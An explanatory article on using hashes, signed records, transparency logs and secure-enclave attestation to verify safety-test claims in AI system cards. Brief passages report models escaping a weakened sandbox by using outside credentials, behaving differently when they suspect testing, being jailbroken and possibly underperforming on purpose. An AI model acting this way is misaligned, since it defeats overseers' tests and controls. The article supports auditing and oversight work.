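# Provenance and attestation as evidence of safety work done before an AI model is released

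## What would it take to check a safety claim in a model card?

In a model card, the developers of an AI model describe what it is for, how they trained and tested it, and its risks and safeguards. For the most capable systems, known as frontier models, developers publish a longer version called a system card. Much of what the public knows about safety testing before a release comes from model and system cards, which companies write about their own products. Researchers in cryptography, computer security and AI governance have proposed ways to back these documents with evidence that outsiders can check. This evidence includes provenance, meaning where a file or result came from and what happened to it afterwards, and attestation, a signed statement that a particular computation took place.

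### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document giving a model's intended use and its test results split by demographic group. A buyer of a face-analysis model could then see, for example, whether it did worse for older women. Google and the model-sharing site Hugging Face adopted the practice. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) write in *LAMINATOR* that a typical card now covers intended use and limitations, the training data and architecture, and the test sets and metrics. The card's weakness, they add, is that whoever trains or sells the model writes it, and readers have to trust what it contains. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that when a model's inner workings are secret, readers must take its test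 results at face value.

System cards have grown far beyond the original idea. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and contains several kinds of safety claim. Many are measured rates, such as how often the model gives an undesirable answer to a harmful request. Others are judgements against a threshold. For example, Anthropic concluded that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts that a novel weapon would need. Still others are reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no case of a behaviour, such as the model deliberately underperforming on tests.

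Some claims describe a change that the developer made. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes one from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which says that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw the models become easier to jailbreak (trick past their safeguards). Other claims compare models. OpenAI writes, for example, that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. Outside groups also do some of the testing, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. But Anthropic states that it ran most of its evaluations in-house.

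In November 2026, Anthropic reported testing Claude Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement if it is real. Three outside organisations tested the underlying model before release, but the sandbox percentages are Anthropic's own. Anyone who wanted to reproduce them would need the scenarios, the scoring code and the exact version of the model.

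### Eight harmful answers to 500 prompts

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model, before release, gave harmful answers to 8 of 500 test prompts, or 1.6%. This example is invented, but claims like it are common. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports the rate of harmless responses instead, which was 98.76% overall, plus or minus 0.29 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's harmless rate on single requests was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

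The sentence about 8 in 500 looks like one fact. It contains at least five claims, and a developer could be right about four of them and wrong about the fifth:

1. The developer ran the test, on these weights, with this harness, at this time.
2. The developer computed the score correctly.
3. The developer left out no other runs.
4. The test measures what matters.
5. The released model is the tested one.

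Model weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The evaluation harness is the code that sends test prompts to the model, collects its answers and scores them. Both keep changing during development. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model throughout training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards; the results it reports come from the final snapshots "unless otherwise specified". The settings used in a test also matter. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had done best on one capability test at high effort, not maximum effort. The error needn't suggest bad faith, and a record made automatically during the run would probably have prevented it.

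Scoring involves judgement, because a person or a program has to decide that those 8 answers were harmful. Developers often use an automated grader, and graders make mistakes. When GPT-5.2's instant version scored worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. Scores can also change after publication. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% after better detection software flagged three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. It marked them wrong without rerunning the test. In the invented example, three more answers judged harmful would raise the rate from 1.6% to 2.2%.

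Omitted runs are harder to notice. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same 500 prompts might produce 8 harmful answers in one run and 13 in the next. If a developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, that result is accurate, but the evidence lacks completeness, which requires records of every relevant run.

Statistics can only partly show whether the test measures what matters. If the 500 prompts were a random sample from some larger set, 8 failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.8% to 3.1%, at 95% confidence. Deciding what that larger set should be is harder. OpenAI builds one of its benchmarks from conversations that represent challenging cases in its production data, so the failure rate on that benchmark doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. A developer with milder prompts could report a lower rate for a worse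 model. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Checking a safety claim also means checking that the model tested is the one customers get. The same weights can be released in more than one form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards that it applies in production. An outside tester may have worked with different weights. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, received an early version of the 5.2 model that was stronger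 at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Models can also change while keeping the same name. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that comparison figures may differ slightly from those in earlier cards because it keeps iterating on its models. None of these cases involves deceit, but South and colleagues note that a better model may cost more to run, which gives a provider a reason to serve a cheaper one than it advertised, a practice called model substitution.

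### From a sentence to a signed record

To tie the 8-in-500 claim to a specific model, a developer would start with a cryptographic hash function, a public algorithm that turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the model's weights gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. If H is the hash function and W the weights, H(W) identifies the weights file exactly without revealing it. South and colleagues use H(W) to tie a published score to a model whose weights stay secret. The digest depends on the file's exact contents, not on how the model behaves, so a copy with slightly rounded weights has an unrelated digest even though it might answer almost identically.

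A digest can also serve as a commitment, which fixes a secret in advance. Before the test, the owner of the 500 prompts publishes H(r, P), where P is the list of prompts and r is a long random number. Including r prevents outsiders from guessing the prompts and checking each guess against the digest. When the owner later reveals r and P, anyone can recompute the digest and confirm that nobody swapped the prompts after seeing the results.

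Digests do not tell a reader who published them. For that the developer needs a digital signature, which rests on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The developer uses its private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. With these parts the developer can assemble a provenance record, a record of where an artefact came from and what people did to it, by whom and when. For the example, the record might consist of:

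- H(W), the digest of the weights
- H(E), the digest of the evaluation harness
- H(P), the digest of the 500 prompts
- H(A), the digest of the model's answers
- the time of the run, the score of 8 out of 500, and the developer's signature over all of it

A developer can sign anything, including a record of a test it never ran. Attestation addresses this by keeping the signing key from the developer. Duddu and colleagues use a secure enclave, a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. The enclave runs code on given inputs and signs the output only if a stated assertion holds, for example that a particular model reached a certain accuracy on a particular test set. The private key never leaves the enclave.

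An auditor who accepts such a signature relies on a root of trust instead of the developer. A root of trust is the party or component whose integrity every later check depends on. Duddu and colleagues assume two: the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the keys inside its enclaves, and outside certifiers, who vouch for matters that a computation cannot settle, such as where a dataset came from. If the manufacturer lies or loses control of its keys, the attestations that rest on those keys are worthless, even if the mathematics is sound.

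### Four meanings of "verified"

Readers can easily infer too much from a record that passes its checks. "Verified" can refer to any of four properties, and in practice some can hold without the others.

A record has integrity if nobody altered it after its author made it, and authenticity if it comes from the party named on it. If a developer's harness counts 80 harmful answers but the developer types 8 and signs, the record still has both. Correctness means that the computation took place as stated: these 500 prompts went into the model with digest H(W), and the harness with digest H(E) counted 8 harmful answers. The safety conclusion is true only if the model is in fact safe enough to release, and a correct run over 500 mild prompts is poor evidence of that.

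An ordinary third-party check can establish that a claim is correct. Duddu and colleagues describe a Hugging Face service that takes a developer's model, computes the metric, and signs the card. This works if the developer is willing to hand over the model and Hugging Face knows how to compute the metric. It does not help with a dataset that the developer may not disclose, or with a claim about how training went.

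A correct test result may still be for a different model from the one customers use. As South and colleagues explain, a proof over a test set shows that some set of weights achieves the score, but not which weights will answer customers' questions later. To show that the weights are the same, the provider has to tie its live answers to the same hash of the weights, H(W).

Cryptography can therefore in principle verify three of the five claims implied by "8 in 500": that the run happened as described, that the harness counted properly, and that the released weights match the tested ones. It can't show that the developer reported every run unless something obliges the developer to register them all. A person has to read the prompts to judge whether they are relevant. Threshold judgements also need a person to assess them, including the one on chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic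 says it holds with some uncertainty. An auditor can check the test results that went into such a judgement, but the judgement itself can't be computed from them.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early statement of the programme is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors from universities, companies and civil-society groups. They argued that published ethics principles were not enough to make developers trustworthy, and that outsiders needed verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough that evidence and argument can help show whether they are true. They sorted the possible mechanisms into institutions, software and hardware. Their recommendations included third-party audits, rewards for people who report safety flaws, audit trails for AI systems, and security features in the chips that run AI.

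Six years later the technical side had enough people for a workshop of its own, which the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May 2026. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes many of the approaches as not yet ready for use at scale and expects that meaningful assurance will need several of them together. The main families are these:

- Signed records and public logs: the developer signs a record of each step and enters it in a public list from which nobody can delete it unnoticed.
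- Secure hardware: a processor runs the test in isolation and signs a statement of which software it ran.
- Zero-knowledge proofs: the developer proves mathematically that the committed weights produced the answers, without revealing the weights.
- Recomputation: a second party runs the same inputs through the same model and compares the outputs.
- Evidence about training: the developer backs claims about the data, the method or the amount of computation that went into the model.
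- Physical measurement: sensors record the power draw of the chips, which gives a coarse picture of what a data centre is doing.

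## What do signed records and public logs prove?

Signed records and public logs are the cheapest way to back a safety claim with evidence. They need only ordinary computers, and software companies already use them to show that nobody tampered with a program on its way to the user. Engineers call this supply-chain security, because most programs contain parts from many suppliers and any of them could make the program insecure.

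The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that producers of AI models adopt the same practice and publish signed claims about each model. The simplest claims give the model's digest, or describe the process and inputs that produced the model. CoSAI also allows claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and gives a benchmark score as an example of P. The invented claim of 8 harmful answers to 500 prompts fits this form. A reader decides whether to trust A, then checks A's signature. If the claim later turns out to be false, the reader can trust A less.

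### The record, field by field

Suppose the developer's record has the entries below, and an auditor has confidential access to the underlying files. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each conversation.

| Field | Entry in the example | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
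| Weights | H(W) | Hashes the weights and compares the digests |
| Test set | H(r, P) | Obtains the random number r and the 500 prompts, hashes them and compares |
| Harness | H(E) | Reads the source code, builds the program and compares its digest |
| Settings | Temperature, system prompt, safeguards on or off | Compares them with the system card and the released product |
| Answers | H(A) | Hashes the file of 500 answers, then reads and rescores them |
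| Result | 8 of 500 | Counts the answers marked harmful |
| Time | 3 March, 14:00 UTC | Compares it with the date on an outside log |
| Signer | The developer's evaluation team | Verifies the signature and confirms whose key it is |

Without that access, a member of the public can verify the signature and see whether two documents give the same H(W), but can't rescore the answers. The developer also has to keep the files. If it deletes the 500 answers, H(A) identifies a file that nobody can inspect.

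The check on the harness works only if the harness's build is reproducible, meaning that anyone can rebuild it from source into an identical file. Otherwise, the auditor can read the source code but can't show that the program that ran came from it.

Computing H(W) takes some care because a large model consists of many files. CoSAI recommends that the producer list the digests of all the files in a manifest and sign the manifest once. Other documents can then identify the model by the manifest's digest. To check a model, the auditor verifies the signature, recomputes each file's digest and rejects the model if any digest differs from the one in the manifest.

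CoSAI also advises producers to sign early, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. For the same reason, the test harness would ideally write and sign the record of results as soon as the run ends, before anyone copies the score into a draft. Not all evaluation software can do this. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for testing AI agents, but the protocol's current release produces unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit. Its developers plan to add digests and signatures.

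### How a transparency log works

A signature doesn't prove when a record was made. In June the developer could sign a record dated March, or quietly replace its March record with a more flattering one. A transparency log is a public, append-only list of signed records in which outsiders can detect later changes. Most such logs are modeled on Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that identify websites to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe the method in detail in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and note that it would work for any kind of data.

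The log's operator arranges the records in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes of hashes. Take a log with four records, R1 to R4, where R3 is the developer's evaluation record:

```
            root4
          /       \
       h12         h34
      /   \       /   \
    h1     h2   h3     h4
    |      |    |      |
    R1     R2   R3     R4
```

The operator hashes each of the four records to get h1 to h4, then hashes those in pairs to get h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4). Hashing these two together gives root4 = H(h12, h34). In the real protocol, the operator adds one byte to the front of each record and a different byte to the front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass one off as the other. The operator signs the root together with the number of records and the time. With SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long, but it depends on every bit of all four records and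 on their order.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. For R3, the operator sends the auditor h4 and h12. The auditor then:

1. hashes R3 to get h3
2. hashes h3 with h4 to get h34
3. hashes h12 with h34 and compares the result with the signed root4

If the two match, R3 is in the log, and the auditor never had to see the other records. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. A log of eight records needs three hashes, and a log of a million needs 20, or 640 bytes.

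A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added records to the log. Suppose four more records arrive. The operator combines R5 to R8 in the same way into a single hash, h5678, and the new root is root8 = H(root4, h5678). An auditor who saved root4 in March needs only h5678 to check that root8 extends it. Suppose instead that R3 first reported 80 harmful answers and the operator later changed the number to 8. That would change h3, h34 and root4, and nobody knows a practical way to find a value that, when hashed with the saved root4, gives the altered tree's root.

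The proof is longer when the earlier log doesn't fill a complete tree. To show that a log of eight records extends an earlier log of three, the operator sends h3, h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor rebuilds the old root from h12 and h3, then the new root from all four. Laurie and colleagues show that the proof for a log of n records never needs more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

All of this works only if an outsider has saved the old root. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to everybody else. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Auditors could catch the operator by comparing the roots they received, but the specification leaves the method to other work.

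The risk of undetected changes is greater if the developer runs the log itself. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for AI audits, in which each entry records one decision, the policy behind it and the supporting evidence. The paper describes the log as local evidence that does not replace a public transparency system. If only one organisation holds the log and the signing key, it can rebuild the entire hash tree with new contents, and nobody else will have an old root to compare with the new one.

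*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this kind of logging for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. An applicant who disputes a decision could check that the file assessed was the one submitted, that nobody edited the assessment afterwards, and that its timestamp is earlier than the dispute. A log alone cannot show which model and instructions produced the assessment, so the proposal relies on a secure enclave for that.

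### Fixing the test plan in advance

Logs are also useful before a test. Suppose the developer writes a plan on 1 March to run the harness once on the 500 committed prompts, with stated settings and a named grader, and to release the model only if at most 10 answers (2%) are harmful. It hashes the plan together with a random number, as it did with the prompts, and enters the digest in a public log. The test takes place on 3 March.

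If 13 answers are harmful, the model has failed. The developer can't afterwards claim that the limit was 15, drop an awkward category of prompts, or choose a more lenient grader, because a plan with any of those changes would have a different digest from the one in the log. If the developer is still training the model on 1 March, it may not know H(W) yet, but the plan can give a rule for choosing the weights, such as using the final snapshot. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol of this kind for auditing AI research agents, in which the tester registers the model, tools, budgets, statistical analysis, and rules for stopping and for selecting a result before the run starts.

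Software can enforce such a plan. *SlowLab* (2026) tests AI agents on a year of experiments that they cannot undo. Its main run would start only if the digests of 167 files matched those of the locked versions, and the researchers committed to the random seeds in advance. But the lock left out the preregistration documents themselves, and the researchers recorded their digests only afterwards.

Researchers in AI often hash their plans now, and a reader can check the result easily. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tells readers to fetch the plan at a named version, recompute its SHA-256 digest and compare it with the printed one. Proof of the date is often missing:

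- *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) admits that only the team's private repository records when it froze the plan.
- *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), on AI models that invent the names of software packages, describes its own commit times as self-attested because the repository was local.
- The team behind *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) calls its plan "pre-specified" and avoids the word "pre-registered", because it filed the plan with no public registry.

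In each case a reader can confirm what the plan contained but has to trust the researchers about when they wrote it. Recording a single digest of the plan in a public log would show that the plan existed by the date of the entry. Developers who want to keep a plan confidential could do the same, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, mentions hashes of non-public preregistrations.

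Plans sometimes have to change for good reasons. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* comes with a list of 20 deviations from its plan. The researchers wrote 13 of them before the first live check, six before they had seen any result for a group, and one after the analysis. A developer could log its amendments in the same way, and an auditor would look hardest at those made after the results. But a log entry dated 1 March doesn't show whether the developer had already tried the test in private in February.

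### Existing standards and their state in 2026

A developer who wanted to publish such records could build on several existing standards, most of which began in ordinary software.

in-toto is a format for attestations about software. Each attestation identifies an artefact by its digest and attaches a "predicate", the part that holds the claim. in-toto publishes a set of predicates that its maintainers have vetted, and in-toto has one for test results, with fields for the result, the configuration, a link, and the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. In the example, 492 prompts would go under "passed" and 8 under "failed". This format suits tests with a clear right answer. It has less to offer when two graders might disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

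SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a producer can show where software came from. Its *Build* page defines four levels. Level 0 requires nothing, and level 1 requires a record of how the producer built the software, which mainly helps to catch mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record to protect against tampering after the build, and level 3 requires a hardened service to prevent tampering during the build. The current version, 1.2, also covers how developers manage source code. SLSA (2025) released its final draft for comment in November 2025, and lists no changes since. A level 3 record for the harness would be good evidence that the program with digest H(E) came from the published code, but would not show that anyone ran the program on the model.

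An attacker who steals a long-lived signing key can sign malicious files in its owner's name, so Sigstore issues certificates that expire quickly and links each signature to an identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has built a model-signing tool on top of Sigstore. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. OpenSSF says that the tool handles models of any format and size, and that producers can use conventional keys instead. Signing takes one command. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person verifying a model has to state whose signature they expect, because a valid signature from a stranger proves little. CoSAI points out that the format could carry a model card as an extra field.

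The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed its standard to record the origin of photographs, audio and video, and has extended it to models. In C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a model's record lists its "ingredients". For a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose), these are the original model and the additional data. Developers can also give each training snapshot its own record. The guidance lists linking a model card to the record only under "future guidance". C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes the underlying specification as an international standard, but that document is about media.

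An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as datasets, software libraries and other models. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were developed for ordinary software, where the lists help companies check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The list alone is weak evidence. C2PA warns that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker could change an entry and update its checksum to match. It suggests signing the files.

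The most general of these efforts is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June as a Proposed Standard, sets out the design. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own registration policy, and adds the statement to its log. It then returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof, which anyone can verify offline.

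Birkholz and colleagues list in-toto, SLSA, SPDX and CycloneDX among the formats that a statement can contain. If a document is large or secret, the issuer can register only its hash. An issuer can also register the same statement with several services, so that nobody has to rely on a single operator's honesty. The IETF hadn't finished all the specifications by mid-2026. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the interface that programs would use to access such a service, was still a draft in May.

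### Atlas: recording the whole pipeline

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype from Intel researchers, combines several of these standards to cover a model's life from raw data to deployment. It attaches a small monitoring program to each stage of the pipeline. The program hashes all the stage's inputs and outputs and signs a record of what happened in between. The stage runs inside a secure enclave, which makes the record harder to fake. Each record also contains the digest of the record for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the finished model back to the original data. The records use C2PA's format and go into a modified version of Sigstore's log.

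A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the digests with known good values. It then confirms that the right software ran in the enclave, and finally follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. The chain should show whether someone skipped a stage or ran the stages out of order.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system while fine-tuning BERT and a language model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, mostly because of the time spent writing records. Checking time was proportional to the size of the model, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half compared with their unoptimised version.

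The researchers describe these measurements as preliminary, and the models were tiny by frontier standards. The ranking system's base models had about 2 billion parameters. An 8% overhead would be very expensive on a frontier training run, though the cost of writing records may not rise in proportion to the cost of training. The researchers also note that attestation was still difficult to support on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. Atlas assumes that the log's operator is honest, and a developer who tests a model outside the monitored pipeline leaves no trace in the log.

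### Who signs released models today

According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which made NGC the first major model hub to do so. OpenSSF thanks contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat for their help with the model-signing project, but helping to write a specification doesn't commit a company to signing its own releases.

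NVIDIA's signatures show that a downloaded model is the one NVIDIA published. This basic integrity is the lowest of CoSAI's three levels of maturity for signing. The highest level includes signed statements about a model's properties, including test results. When a company offers a model only over the internet, signing the weights does little for customers because they never receive the file to check.

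### A false result passes the same checks

A developer whose harness counted 80 harmful answers can still enter 8 in the record, sign it and log it. The signature and the inclusion proof will both verify, and the false count will meet the limit of 10 set in the plan from 1 March. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it, and that the statement may be false.

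The detailed fields make the lie harder. An auditor who obtains the answers behind H(A) can rescore them and will find 80 harmful ones, so the developer would have to replace 72 of them with harmless text before hashing the file. To catch that forgery, the auditor would have to run the prompts through the model again or have evidence from secure hardware that these answers came from these weights, because the altered answers would look fine when read.

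Even a record that nobody has checked limits the explanations a developer can give if contrary evidence surfaces later. Say a regulator obtains the weights a year after release, confirms that they match H(W), and repeats the test with the logged prompts and settings. The count may not be exactly 80, because the model's answers vary from run to run. But if the true rate is around 16%, a score of 8 in 500 is almost nine standard deviations below the expected 80, too far to be explained by chance. If the only evidence were a sentence in a system card, the developer could reply that it had tested an earlier snapshot, used different prompts or set a different temperature. The signed record rules out those explanations, and it shows who made the claim and that they had made it by a certain date.

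The developer could still claim that someone stole its signing key. Birkholz and colleagues think it is important that issuers communicate clearly when this happens. If the developer first mentioned the theft after the regulator's test, the claim would be hard to believe.

CoSAI overstates the protection that signing gives producers when it writes that they become "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if a model fails. A signature can help a producer show that somebody else altered the model after release. But if the producer signed a false claim, the signature is evidence against the producer. The penalty for a false claim is a legal matter, which Birkholz and colleagues leave outside their standard.

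## How can secure hardware prove that a safety test was run?

A developer can sign a record that reports 8 harmful answers when its test harness counted 80. A secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, makes this much harder because it runs the harness itself and keeps the signing key from the developer. If the developer alters the harness to always report 8, the signed statement identifies a different program, and an auditor can reject it.

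Secure enclaves, also known as trusted execution environments, encrypt their memory and block access from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The first generation, such as Intel's SGX, protects a single program. Later designs, such as Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. This gives them more room for the large programs that run AI models. Companies often use enclaves to keep data secret from the cloud provider whose computers they rent. A safety test also relies on the enclave to prevent the computer's owner from interfering with the program while it runs.

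### Remote attestation, step by step

An enclave uses remote attestation to prove to a distant party which software it is running. Suppose an auditor wants evidence that the developer really ran the 500 prompts. Chips differ in the details, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker gives each processor a secret, from which the processor derives a private signing key. The maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
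2. The developer starts the enclave. The machine hashes each layer of software before running it, beginning with the firmware and ending with the harness. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The harness reads and hashes the weights and prompts, runs the test and scores the answers.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and the harness's output. The output consists of H(W), H(r, P), H(A) and the score of 8 out of 500. Space in the report is tight, so it often holds a digest of the output instead.
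6. The auditor checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the values it expects from an honest harness.

Many chips store the measurements as a chain. A register starts at m0 = 0, and when the first layer of software L1 loads, the chip replaces the value with m1 = H(m0, H(L1)). The next layer gives m2 = H(m1, H(L2)), and so on. Software can add to the register but can't reset it. A doctored operating system therefore can't remove its own hash, which is added to the chain before the system starts to run.

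The nonce shows that the processor signed the report after the auditor asked for it. Without a nonce, the developer could resend an old report, perhaps one from a machine whose firmware turned out to have a security hole. The auditor also has to read the report's smaller fields, which in an SGX report include version numbers and whether the enclave was in debug mode, according to Duddu and colleagues. A report made in debug mode is worthless as evidence because that mode lets the machine's owner look inside the enclave.

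The measurements in step 2 usually don't cover the weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) found with Amazon's enclaves, in *Attestable Audits*, that model files are so large that the developer may have to transfer them after the enclave has started. The harness hashes the weights instead, and the auditor accepts H(W) because the measured harness contains honest hashing code. If that code hashed the file and then reopened it to load the model, the developer could swap the file in between. LAMINATOR, built by Duddu and colleagues, avoids this by hashing each file as it reads it into the enclave's memory. If the developer can pass in test settings from outside, such as a temperature or a system prompt, the harness also has to include them in its signed output.

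In step 6, the auditor must already know which measurements to expect. A measurement is only a digest, so it doesn't show what the program does. The auditor has to read the source code, build the program and the software beneath it, and hash the result. As with a signed record, this works only if the build is reproducible. Otherwise, a newer compiler or an embedded date can change the digest, and the auditor can't tell that harmless difference from a malicious one. Schnabl and colleagues therefore publish their enclave's software image and build scripts so that anyone can rebuild and inspect the test environment.

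Even with a perfect match, someone has to judge the code. A harness that counted an answer as harmful only if it contained the word "bomb" would pass every step above. Duddu and colleagues give an example from training with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model reveals about any individual in its training data. An attestation can confirm that the developer ran a program for this kind of training, but not that the program implements the technique correctly.

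### LAMINATOR: linking data, model and answers

Duddu and colleagues use attestation to back what they call property cards. These include the familiar model card, the datasheet that describes a dataset, and a new type, the inference card, which describes a single answer from a model. LAMINATOR has four kinds of enclave, and each signs a different sort of statement:

| Enclave | Inputs | Signed statement | Added time |
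|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Training data | The data has a stated property, such as a given ratio of women to men | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training | Training data, model architecture, settings | This training run produced this model | At most 0.32% |
| Metric | Model, test set | The model has this accuracy, fairness or robustness on the test set | At most 0.35% for accuracy |
| Inference | Model, one input | The model gave this output for this input | 40% to 3,955% |

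The hypothetical test of 500 prompts would run in the metric enclave. A small Python script does the measuring, and developers can write new scripts for any property that Python can compute. If an automated grader decides which answers are harmful, it has to run inside the enclave too. If people do the grading, the enclave can attest to the model's answers but not to the graders' verdicts.

The statements are more useful in combination. Suppose the training enclave signs a statement that dataset D produced model M, the metric enclave signs a statement that M scored 81% on test set T, and the inference enclave signs a statement that M gave a certain answer. All three include the digest of M, so a reader can match them and conclude that the answer came from a model trained on D that scored 81% on T. The inference statement alone would be of little use to someone who didn't know how good M was.

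LAMINATOR leaves the origin of D and the quality of T to outside certifiers. In the running example, an independent body might examine the 500 prompts and sign a statement that the set with digest H(r, P) is a fair test of harmful requests.

The reader also needs to know which enclave programs are approved to produce which claims. Otherwise, a developer could write a program that only prints "8 of 500", run it in a genuine enclave and get a valid signature. LAMINATOR's verifier keeps a list that links each approved program's measurement to the claims it may produce, and rejects everything else. In the prototype, the researchers wrote this list into the verifier by hand. A full system would need an endorser whom readers trust to examine the programs.

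The overheads in the table need some care. Duddu and colleagues compared attested work with the same work already running in an enclave, so the percentages leave out the cost of the enclave itself. Producing a signature took about 17 to 32 milliseconds whatever the task, and hashing took longer for larger files. This is trivial beside a training run but large beside a single answer from a tiny model, which took less than a millisecond in the worst case. The researchers suggest signing answers in batches. Another remedy is for the enclave to create an ordinary signing key when it starts, attest to that key once, and use it for every later answer. This brought the overhead for single answers down to between 17% and 117%. (The paper's table prints these values as fractions in a row labelled as percentages.)

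The models were also very small, with at most 14.7 million parameters, and everything ran on a CPU. Training a model with 2 million parameters to classify film reviews took 59 hours. LAMINATOR shows that signing and hashing add little to a long computation, but it doesn't estimate the resources needed to run a frontier model in an enclave.

### Attestable Audits: testing a language model

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, tried the method on a real language model. Their design has three protocols. The first, "prepare", is an optional step for models too large to fit in the enclave. The enclave starts, creates a new key pair, and includes the public key in its attestation report. After checking the report, the developer encrypts the model so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The enclave then compresses the model by quantisation, storing each weight with fewer bits.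 It hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that the compressed model came from the original.

In the audit protocol, the developer and the auditor each check the enclave's report before sending anything. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and prompts. The enclave runs the test in an inner sandbox so that malicious code in the test or the model can't tamper with the measurements. It releases a single overall score, publishes an attestation to a transparency log and shuts down. After release, a third protocol, called inference, lets a customer check that an answer came from the audited model.

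Schnabl and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about what the enclave signs at the end of an audit. The text describes a signature that binds the result to the digests of the model and the test, but in the pseudocode the signature covers only the two digests, and the enclave publishes the result separately. A working system would have to sign the result too, or the developer could attach a better score to a genuine attestation. The published protocols also leave out protection against replayed reports, which the researchers acknowledge a real deployment would need.

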